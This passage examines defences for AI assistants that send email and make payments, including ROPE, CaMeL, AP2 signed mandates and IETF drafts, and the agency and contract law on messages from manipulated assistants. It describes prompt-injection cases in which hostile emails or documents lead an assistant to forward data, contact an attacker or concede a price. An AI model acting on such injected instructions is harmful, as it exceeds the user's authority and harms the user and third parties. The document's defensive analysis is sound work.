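A design that checks individual values may avoid some of this loss. Several of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value, such as a recipient, only if it traces back to the user. Ma and colleagues tested it on Li and colleagues' tasks. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of the tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence, and the attack success rate fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. Completion fell further with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Researchers who did not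 help to build the defence still need to confirm these results.

A fixed plan for "Reply to Sam and set up a meeting" can include steps to find Sam's email, extract the time he proposes, check the calendar, write a reply and invite him. If Sam also asks for the agenda and wants Priya to come, the plan may have no step for either. The assistant can then show the user both requests and ask whether to carry them out. If the user agrees, that answer is a new trusted instruction, and the planning model can write a plan for sending the agenda and inviting Priya.

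## Signed mandates: from payments to email and calendars

CaMeL applies its limits inside the user's own software, so if an assistant writes to Sam, he can't check what the user allowed it to do. A signed mandate records the limits in a form that other people's software can check. Payment companies have developed this idea furthest, because a shop needs evidence that its customer agreed to a purchase. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would extend it to other actions, including sending messages.

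### How a mandate works for payments

The most developed example is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in without passwords. The group's members are still working on the specification.

The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers two situations. A user who is present approves the finished order. A user who will be away approves limits in advance, and the agent may then place an order that meets them. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the limits allow one pair of gold sneakers from one shop, for at most $200, within an hour. The purchase works like this:

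1. The agent drafts the mandate, which includes the agent's own public key.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows the draft to the user. If the user approves, the software signs the mandate and passes it to the agent. AP2 calls this an open mandate, because it doesn't yet refer to a particular order.
3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the shop signs a record of the order.
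4. The agent's software signs a closed mandate for that order with the agent's private key. Hashes tie the closed mandate to the shop's record and to the open mandate, so nobody can attach it to a different order.
5. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures, the hashes and every limit. Each then returns a signed receipt that reports success or an error.

AP2 splits the permission into two mandates. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers the items, and the payment companies check the Payment Mandate, which covers the amount and the payee. These checks must run in ordinary code, never in a language model. If the checking software doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat that limit as failed.

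Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, either the user's device or the company that provides the agent can sign the open mandate. The device signs with a digital credential from an issuer that the shop trusts. The company signs with its own key after the user has approved the text on the company's screen. Having the company sign is simpler to set up, but the shop then has to rely on the company's claim that the user agreed. The company must also prevent the agent from accessing the signing key.

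Someone who steals a copy of the open mandate can't use it, because only the agent's private key can produce a valid closed one. The key doesn't protect against an attacker who has manipulated the agent itself, so AP2 suggests that ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before signing it.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection and treat every language model as a potential attacker, so they aim to limit the damage. A manipulated agent might buy the sneakers at a bad price, but it couldn't pay more than $200 or pay another shop. It could still try to use the same mandate for several orders of $199 each. AP2 requires the agent's software to wait for a receipt rejecting one order before it tries another, and it allows the payment companies to refuse overlapping orders but doesn't require them to.

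An open mandate should expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished the task. Version 0.2 has no procedure for revoking one earlier. The documentation recommends that the shopping app let users manage their active mandates, but it gives a shop no standard way to learn that a user has withdrawn one.

Mastercard's similar project, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, is a version 0.1 draft of a layered credential intended to prove that an agent stayed within the authority a person delegated to it. According to Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, it links the user to a cryptographic key, records the limits on the agent, and shows the shop and the card issuer only what each needs. It is compatible with AP2 but doesn't depend on it. Fintech News Singapore reports that Mastercard developed it with Google and planned to build it into its own service for agent payments.

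### What a valid login leaves open

The problem behind these projects is broader than payments. *Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026) describes it as a gap between when a person authorises an agent and when the agent later acts, with the person away. The agent's login or token shows that it may act, but not that this particular action is within what the person agreed to.

Access scopes don't close the gap because they permit a type of action regardless of its details. Logs don't close it either. The system that acted writes the log after the message has been sent, so an outsider has to trust that the system recorded its actions accurately.

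AP2 closes the gap for purchases, but its limits concern things like amounts, payees and payment methods. Yossif lists sending a message on someone's behalf among the actions that such mandates don't cover. But AP2 lets others define new types of mandate, so its general model could include limits on email.

In January 2025, before AP2 existed, South, Marro and colleagues set out the wider goal in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They argued that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the necessary permissions. They proposed adding credentials for agents to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use to grant access and sign users in.

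South and colleagues also criticise today's limits as one-sided, because the service at the other end has no information about them. In their example, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal treats it as able to use the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a person review the video. Similarly, it would help Sam to know that an assistant may arrange meetings but not negotiate.

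### The proposals and their authors

Two drafts from 2026 propose formats for such permissions. Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, divides a mandate into the actions an agent may take, the limits on them and the period of validity. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, has the user sign a "delegation receipt" before the agent starts work. The receipt includes a hash of the developer's instructions to the agent, so that a verifier can detect later changes to them. The receipt goes into a public log designed to expose tampering.

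Yossif, Kroehl and Nelson submitted their drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The drafts are individual proposals, not standards. They lapse after six months unless someone replaces them, and Nelson's current version expires on 15 December 2026.

Some of those proposing signed mandates have a commercial interest in them. Nelson's company, Authproof, offers a hosted service that implements the protocol. Kroehl works for CryptoKRI GmbH, and the examples in Kroehl's draft rely on a registry called MolTrust to issue mandates and report their status. Yossif's draft lists no employer. Google and Mastercard also benefit if people trust agents to buy things.

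The draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) reports that several dozen individual proposals address some part of agent identity or delegation. It adds that in June 2026 the IETF's OAuth group formally took up work on agents that act for users, so an eventual standard may differ a lot from any of these proposals.

### A mandate for email

Suppose the user wants an assistant to arrange meetings with Sam and Priya for two weeks. In plain fields, the mandate might contain the following:

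| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Signed by | The user |
| Given to | The assistant, identified by its public key |
| Allowed actions | Send calendar invitations and reply to emails |
| Recipients | Sam and Priya only, listed by full address |
| Office hours | Send messages and schedule meetings only from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday, London time |
| Daily limit | Five invitations |
| Attachments | None |
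| Forwarding | Never |
| Valid | 7 to 18 December 2026 |

"Office hours" in this list could refer to when the assistant sends a message or to when the meeting takes place, and the mandate must specify which so that a program can apply the limit.

Now suppose the assistant tries to send four messages on the same day:

| Message | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An invitation to Sam and Priya for Tuesday at 14:00, the third that day | Goes out | It meets every limit |
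| An invitation to Sam for Wednesday at 10:00, the sixth that day | Does not go out | It exceeds the daily limit |
| Sam's last email, forwarded to an address outside the list | Does not go out | The mandate forbids forwarding, and the recipient is not listed |
| A reply to Sam that accepts $8,000 for work the user had priced at $10,000 | Goes out | It meets every limit |

Ordinary software can decide the first three by comparing fields, no matter how persuasive the email that prompted them is. Yossif distinguishes hard limits, which nothing may cross, from limits that return the decision to the user. The ban on forwarding could be a hard limit, while a sixth invitation could wait for the user's approval. Kroehl's format has a "hold" setting for such cases, and the user can then sign an approval for that action only.

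A signature alone can't enforce a limit of five invitations, because it doesn't record how many have been sent. The software that checks the mandate, called the verifier, has to keep count. Kroehl says a verifier that can't do this must reject any mandate with a compulsory rate limit. Kroehl also warns that permission for one transfer of up to $1,000 doesn't stop an agent from obtaining the same permission again, because the limit applies to each transfer, not to the total.

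Nelson's draft has the opposite problem. Under a literal reading of one passage, a check rejects any receipt that an agent presents twice in the same session, which would block even the second invitation. Another passage describes the same check as blocking only simultaneous use.

The ban on forwarding also wouldn't stop an assistant from copying Sam's email into a new message. The list of recipients would still keep that message from reaching an outsider, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from pasting Priya's confidential email into a reply to Sam. Preventing that would take labels like CaMeL's.

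### Why the price gets through

The reply conceding $2,000 goes to an approved person, during office hours, without an attachment, but the problem is a sentence in its text. AP2 can cap a price because the shop puts the price in a separate field, which a program can compare with the limit, while an email has no such field. One part of Kroehl's format allows only three kinds of test: whether a field contains an exact text, whether it contains one of several listed texts, and whether a whole number lies within a range. A program can't use any of these tests to identify "we can do it for eight" as a concession.

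Yossif requires every verifier to reach the same verdict on the same action and mandate. A language model that checks whether the reply makes an offer might not meet this requirement, because it could classify the same reply differently on another occasion. A model could still review the messages that a mandate allows, as a separate check with the usual error rate.

To close the gap, the user would have to remove replies from the mandate and limit the title and description of invitations to a few fixed texts, such as "Project meeting", which a program can check. If those fields were unrestricted, the assistant could still accept the price there. With these limits, the assistant could arrange meetings unsupervised, but the user would have to approve every reply.

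### Checking a message before it goes out

The software that checks a mandate can run on the user's side or the recipient's. On the user's side, it would be a gateway, a program between the assistant and the mail provider that sends only the messages the mandate allows.

For this to work, the assistant must have no other way to send anything, so the gateway should hold the token for the user's account and keep it from the assistant. The gateway also has to cover calendar events and web requests, because attackers have used both to get data out. It has to examine the final message, including any blind-copied recipients, instead of the assistant's description of it. If the gateway runs on several machines, they need a shared count of the day's invitations, or the assistant could send five through each.

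Nelson explains that a signed document isn't enough without this kind of control, because a compromised agent program could submit its receipt to the verifier, get an answer and then ignore the limits. Nelson's remedy is to enforce the limits in the core of the operating system, with special hardware that confirms which software is running. For an online mail account, keeping the token in the gateway seems a simpler way to do much the same thing.

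A gateway's great advantage is that nobody else has to change anything. A company could install one for its own staff, and Sam's mail software would work as before.

The mandate also may not need a signature. If the mail provider stores the user's limits on a settings page and enforces them itself, a signature adds little. According to AP2's specification, ordinary web security is enough when two conventional programs communicate without an agent between them. A signature becomes useful when the mandate passes through the assistant or another company, because the gateway can then detect whether someone has added a recipient or extended the end date. The signature also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's own records.

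### Checking a message when it arrives

Verification by the recipient is more ambitious. Sam's software would check the mandate before showing him the message, so he wouldn't have to trust the user's assistant or its gateway. This would require:

- a standard way to attach a mandate to an email or invitation
- software on Sam's side that can read it
- a reliable link between the signing key and the user's address
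- a signature by the assistant that covers this exact message
- a way to find out whether the user has withdrawn the mandate

Ordinary mail software doesn't appear to check mandates of this kind today. AP2 defines mandate types only for checkouts and payments. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes a header that carries a chain of permissions for web requests, not mail. DKIM doesn't record what the user allowed.

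Mandates are easier to introduce in online shopping than in email. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a related set of rules for online shopping. According to its documentation, a shop declares in a public profile that it supports AP2 mandates, and they apply only if the shopping platform supports them too. An email sender usually has no comparable way to find out whether a stranger's mail software can check mandates.

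Mandates are also harder to require for email than for payments. A shop that follows AP2 must receive a mandate before it completes an agent's order. Sam can't require one for every email from the user, because the user writes some of them personally, without a mandate. A manipulated assistant could therefore leave out the mandate, and its message would look like any other email from the user. To prevent this, the assistant could have its own address, or a gateway could attach the mandate to everything the assistant sends, though Sam's protection would then depend on the gateway.

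The daily limit doesn't suit this kind of check either. Sam's software could count the invitations he receives but not those that went only to Priya, so under Kroehl's rule on compulsory rate limits, it would have to reject every message sent under this mandate. Payment companies can enforce a total budget more easily, because one company may handle all the payments from an account. For email, the count is best left to the gateway.

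Sam would still know that software wrote the message, who it was acting for and what it was allowed to do. If the assistant exceeded its limits, he could find out without asking its maker. The mandate could also help with the price concession, which no program in this example can detect. If it included the line "This assistant arranges meetings and cannot agree prices," Sam could understand that and might call the user before relying on the $8,000.

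The two formats treat such a line differently. Kroehl recommends including a readable statement of purpose, mainly for audit logs. Nelson bans ordinary language from the fields that define an agent's permissions, because programs can't apply it consistently. A mandate for email could have strict fields for the software and a plain sentence for Sam, as long as nobody mistakes the sentence for an enforced limit. The law of apparent authority would determine whether the sentence changes what Sam can hold the user to.

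Sam doesn't need to learn who else is on the user's list. AP2 uses selective disclosure, which replaces the entries with hashes and lets the agent reveal only the relevant ones. Sam's software could then confirm that he is on the list without receiving Priya's address. Kroehl's format is less private in one respect, because its records of each decision contain the tested values and limits in readable form. Kroehl acknowledges this and tells verifiers to protect the records as carefully as the transactions.

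### Withdrawing a mandate

If the user changes their mind on 9 December, the mandate still has nine days to run. A gateway can easily handle this by deleting the mandate and blocking the next message. The withdrawal is harder to enforce in recipients' software, because the signature remains mathematically valid after the user withdraws consent.

Nelson's draft handles revocation through a public log. The user signs a notice that identifies the receipt, and the log publishes the notice with a timestamp. Verifiers must check for revocation before anything else. The draft recommends that notices reach all active verifiers within 60 seconds. If a revocation arrives while the agent is working, the agent may finish a harmless step such as reading but must abort a destructive one, and it cannot recall an email it has already sent.

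Kroehl lets a mandate include an address where verifiers can check whether it is still valid. But the current draft postpones these lookups until verifiers have a safe way to make outside requests. Until then, a verifier that can't perform the lookup must reject the mandate, which is safe but could make a mandate with a revocation address unusable.

McGuinness suggests keeping the mandate on the server that issues access tokens. The server would keep a lasting record of what the user approved and check it whenever deriving new permissions from it. The user could cancel the record without waiting for the tokens to expire. This would suit a mail provider, which already issues the tokens, but it is less useful to a recipient who wants independent proof.

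Short mandates reduce the need for any of this, but they take more of the user's time. If the email mandate lasted one day instead of two weeks, the user would have to sign it on each of ten working days. By the end of the second week, they might not be reading it closely.

### Objections and replies

Proponents and critics agree that a manipulated assistant can do harm without breaking its mandate. AP2's designers respond that the limits still restrict the loss. This argument is strong for payments, where a $200 cap limits the damage to that amount. The email mandate also allows at most 50 invitations over the ten working days, but the number of messages is a poor measure of harm, since the reply conceding $2,000 was a single email.

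Nelson's draft offers a more direct defence. In its example, a receipt permits an agent to send email, and a hostile document contains an instruction to write to an attacker's address. The receipt can list the sources whose instructions the agent may follow, such as the user or a verified tool. If the instruction came from the document, the verifier blocks the action.

The idea resembles CaMeL's separation of trusted and untrusted text, and it has the same difficulty when the user wants the assistant to do what an email asks. The check also depends on an accurate record of where the instruction came from, which a language model can't be trusted to supply. In Nelson's algorithm, the check runs only if the agent program, or the software around it, includes a source with the proposed action.

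It is also hard to decide how broad a mandate should be. Permission to "manage my email" would give the user very little protection, while a mandate that lists every meeting in advance would save them no work. Yossif accepts that a badly chosen boundary can return too few decisions to the person, or so many that they end up approving every action. The proposed remedy is to let routine actions through and refer only exceptional ones. But most of the rules in Yan's experiment were "ask", and a signature doesn't make it easier to predict what will come up.

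Nelson's draft proposes a trial run, which is meant to help users choose which permissions to grant. The agent simulates the task without access to anything real, and the software records what it tries to use. The user then reviews a plain-language summary and signs only the permissions they accept. This should work for repetitive tasks, but it is less suited to a mailbox because the emails that will create unusual requests haven't arrived during the trial.

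A user who refuses to grant broad permission in advance will get more questions later. Nelson notes that a developer could wear users down with constant requests for extra permission, and recommends a minimum interval between them. This would make the requests less frequent, but wouldn't ensure that users read them.

If the user's key is secure, a signature proves that the user approved a particular text, but not that they understood what it allowed. Nelson calls this the "semantic gap" and gives the example of someone who lets an agent write to their calendar without meaning to let it delete every event. In AP2 the agent drafts the text, so an agent already under an attacker's influence could add an extra recipient. The trusted surface would display the address accurately, but the user would still have to notice it.

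AP2 requires the agent to first restate its interpretation of the user's request, which the user must then confirm, for instance with a fingerprint. This is clearly better than relying on a model's interpretation of a casual request. But a fingerprint doesn't show how carefully the user read the text, and people in Hossain and colleagues' study approved some bad requests even with the clearest screen. The name "Verifiable Intent" therefore overstates what others can verify, which is only the text that the user approved.

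The evidence can also count against the user. AP2 keeps mandates and receipts so that nobody can later deny what they agreed to. These records help the user if an agent exceeded its limits, but they help the other side if it made a bad decision within them. Sam could use the email mandate to show that the user had authorised the assistant to reply to him. Unless the mandate also said that the assistant couldn't agree prices, it might strengthen his claim to the $8,000 deal.

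## Air Canada's chatbot and the law on who is bound by a message

If Sam insists on the $8,000 price, whether it is binding depends on rules that courts developed for human representatives and legislators later adapted to simple programs. The best-known decision about a machine's words settled a dispute between Air Canada and a customer over a partial refund. It involved the airline's chatbot rather than email or a personal assistant.

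### The chatbot's advice on refunds

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver after a grandmother died in Ontario. The site's chatbot said that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after flying, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline would not pay.

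British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one page against another.

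Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Negligent misrepresentation compensates people who relied on a careless statement, but it does not enforce a promise. On that ground, Sam might recover money he spent because of the email, but he would not necessarily get the work for $8,000. For that he needs a contract, so he has to show that the email counts as the user's acceptance. The tribunal did not discuss when a representative's words bind someone else.

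In a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada had not explained its main argument or produced the contract terms it relied on. The duty of care arose because Moffatt was the airline's customer, and a private person emailing an acquaintance may not owe such a duty. The case also did not involve anyone manipulating the chatbot.

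California has since written a similar principle into statute, a change that the law firm Baker Botts dates to 1 January 2026. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

### Actual and apparent authority

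Agency law governs people who act for others. A representative has actual authority when the person they represent (the principal) has granted it, expressly or by implication. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a user's settings could be evidence of an express grant to an AI assistant, and that repeatedly letting the assistant do a type of task could imply one.

Apparent authority depends on what the recipient reasonably believes because of the principal's words or conduct. The representative cannot create it alone by claiming to have permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the other common name for apparent authority, ostensible authority.

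Suppose the user employs a human assistant and has privately forbidden any price below $10,000. The assistant nevertheless accepts Sam's offer of $8,000. Under ordinary agency law, the result would depend on what else had happened:

| Other facts | Does the price bind the user? |
|---|---|
| The user had told Sam that the assistant handles prices | Yes, if Sam reasonably relied on this |
| The user had regularly honoured prices the assistant agreed with Sam | Probably, because this conduct also suggests authority |
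| The assistant had only ever arranged meetings with Sam | Probably not |
| The user had told Sam that the assistant could not agree prices | No |
| The user later learned of the deal and knowingly took its benefits | Yes, even if the assistant had no authority |

The private limit does not help the user in the first two cases because Sam could not have known about it. The user may have a separate claim against the assistant for disobeying. The last case is ratification, in which the principal accepts an unauthorised act afterwards. A user who discovers an unwanted deal should therefore object promptly and not start the work.

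### Why software is not a legal agent

An AI assistant does not fit these rules exactly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes a standard American definition of agency, in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Software cannot agree to anything. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), there appears to be a consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law, although some scholars would treat them as "constructive agents".

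Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the leading American restatement of agency law, regards an AI agent as an instrument of its user, but she thinks apparent authority could still help decide who is liable when someone presents such a tool to others. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, Mik (2026) replies that if the software is just a tool, its user may be liable without that doctrine. Apparent authority also requires the recipient to believe that two parties are involved, and Mik doubts that shoppers distinguish Amazon from its bot.

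Mik's objection is even stronger for email. The message usually carries only the user's name, so Sam would think the user had written it. He would have no belief about an assistant's authority and would argue that the user had accepted his offer. It would not help the user that the assistant had only ever arranged meetings, because Sam would not have known there was an assistant.

If the assistant were treated as a legal agent, a user might also be deemed to know what was in emails that only the assistant had read. Agency law can treat a principal as knowing what the agent knows if the facts are material to the agent's duties.

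### How electronic transaction laws treat automated messages

American law on electronic transactions also treats the program as a tool. The main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted it. Section 14 of the act allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew the terms. It also allows a contract between a program and a person, which is Sam's situation. The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* notes that the federal E-SIGN Act likewise recognises contracts made through "electronic agents".

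Under these rules, the user cannot escape the deal merely because nobody reviewed the email. Under section 9 of UETA, the email counts as the user's if it was the user's act. The official comments extend this to the acts of the user's software, on the ground that a tool has no will of its own, but their example is a computer that orders stock under preset rules. The drafters foresaw programs that could learn and devise their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition.

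If the user had approved the email, a person would have reviewed it, and the user could hardly deny that sending it was their own act. An approval request therefore protects a user who notices the wrong price, but weakens the legal position of one who approves the email without reading it.

The United Nations trade law commission's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. With an email assistant, most of these point to the user. The article covers only whose action it was, and other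 law determines the consequences.

An American court also focused on the user when Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser agent shops on Amazon's site for users. On 4 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the user, not Perplexity, was probably the one "accessing" Amazon's computers. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls it the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

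The ruling concerned only a preliminary order, and it applied computer-access law, not contract law. *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, in The National Law Review, explains that the ruling depended on the user's own browser communicating with Amazon. The court's reasoning may therefore not apply to an assistant that reaches a mailbox from its provider's servers.

### When a stranger causes the message

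If a stranger's email manipulated the assistant into accepting Sam's price, and Sam didn't know about the manipulation, the dispute would depend largely on whether a court saw it as more like a break-in or a deceived employee. If a hacker steals the user's password and writes to Sam, the user can argue that someone else sent the message, and the UETA comments allow evidence of forgery. If a stranger lies to an employee who has authority to agree prices, the employee still acts for the user, and Sam can usually rely on the agreed price.

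A manipulated assistant has features of both. The stranger decided what the message said, as a hacker would, but the user's own software sent it, using access the user had granted. Technical evidence would probably favour Sam, because the email would pass the DKIM check.

UNCITRAL's approach is closer to the case of the deceived employee. It attributes the message to the user, then offers countries an optional Article 8 that covers unexpected actions, including those caused by third-party interference. Under that article, Sam could not rely on the message if the user could not reasonably have expected it and Sam knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A 20% discount would give Sam little reason for suspicion, so the user would probably lose. If the assistant had agreed to do the work for $80, Sam should have realised that something was wrong. If Sam had planted the instructions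 himself, he would have known that the user did not expect the message.

A good argument for placing the loss on the user is that the user, unlike an innocent recipient, chose the assistant, benefits from it and can decide whether it sends messages without approval. UNCITRAL likewise starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. But an ordinary user cannot test how well a model resists manipulation, and can eliminate the risk only by not letting the assistant send anything.

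The provider is better placed to reduce that risk, because it trains and tests the model. It could also spread the cost of rare losses across all its customers. But it doesn't know the user's lowest price and may have warned the user to keep approval on. Sam could keep his deal even if the provider had to pay, because the user could honour the price and then claim the $2,000 from the provider. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims open, but a contract may restrict them. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

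Placing the loss on Sam is easier to justify if he has not yet acted on the email. If the user writes an hour later to explain the mistake, Sam loses a good bargain but is otherwise no worse off. Placing the loss on him is harder to justify once he has turned down another supplier.

UETA already gives a limited right to withdraw to people who make an error while dealing with someone else's software. They can sometimes cancel if the software gave them no chance to correct the error, provided they report it promptly, return or destroy anything they received as instructed, and have not benefited from it. This could help Sam if he mistyped an offer to the assistant, but the user of a faulty assistant must rely on the general law of mistake. Legislators could create a similar right for users of manipulated assistants, limited to cases in which the recipient had not yet relied on the message.

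No court appears to have decided who bears the loss when a stranger manipulates a personal email assistant. In June 2026, Mondaq described responsibility for AI agents in the United States as unsettled. Two months later, Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* still said that a court would "eventually decide" whether a business must honour an agreement its AI made.

New proposals do not settle who is bound by a message either. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which two US senators announced on 1 October 2026, targets agents that hack computer systems. In Europe, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms that businesses could put in their contracts. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025 but had not approved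 this draft when it appeared in May 2026.

### Does anyone have to tell Sam that an AI wrote the message?

UNCITRAL considered requiring disclosure but left the question to other laws, such as those on AI and consumer protection. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This may not cover an assistant writing from its user's mailbox, because Sam is arguably dealing with the user.

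California's bot law, as enacted in 2018, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them in a sale or an election. It defines a bot as an account whose activity is wholly or almost wholly automated. A mailbox that the user also writes from personally would probably fall outside that definition.

Even where disclosure is required, a line such as "An AI assistant wrote this" would not show what the assistant is allowed to agree to. Sam might reasonably assume that the user had authorised it to negotiate.

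### What notice of the limits would change

A signed mandate shown to Sam could fill that gap. If it barred the assistant from agreeing prices, Sam could no longer reasonably believe that the assistant had authority to accept $8,000. It would also help the user under UNCITRAL's Article 8, because Sam should then have known that the user did not expect the acceptance.

A notice works only if it reaches the recipient. A limit stored in a field that his mail software never displays is weak evidence that he knew of it, although a business whose software routinely checks mandates might find it harder to claim it didn't know. A notice also wouldn't help much if the manipulated assistant could leave it out.

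The notice can be effective without a signature. Before the assistant starts work, the user could write to Sam once and explain that it cannot agree prices. Sam would have that message in his own inbox, and a later hostile email could not undo it. A signature would mainly help to prove what the notice said and who approved it.

The user's later conduct also matters. If the user tells Sam that the assistant can't agree prices but then honours three prices it agreed, Sam has reason to think the limit no longer applies.

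People who do business regularly can also agree in advance how to treat automated messages, and Article 7 would recognise that agreement. For example, the user and Sam could agree that no change of price counts until the user confirms it by phone. A manipulated assistant could still send the email accepting $8,000, but Sam would have to call the user before relying on it.
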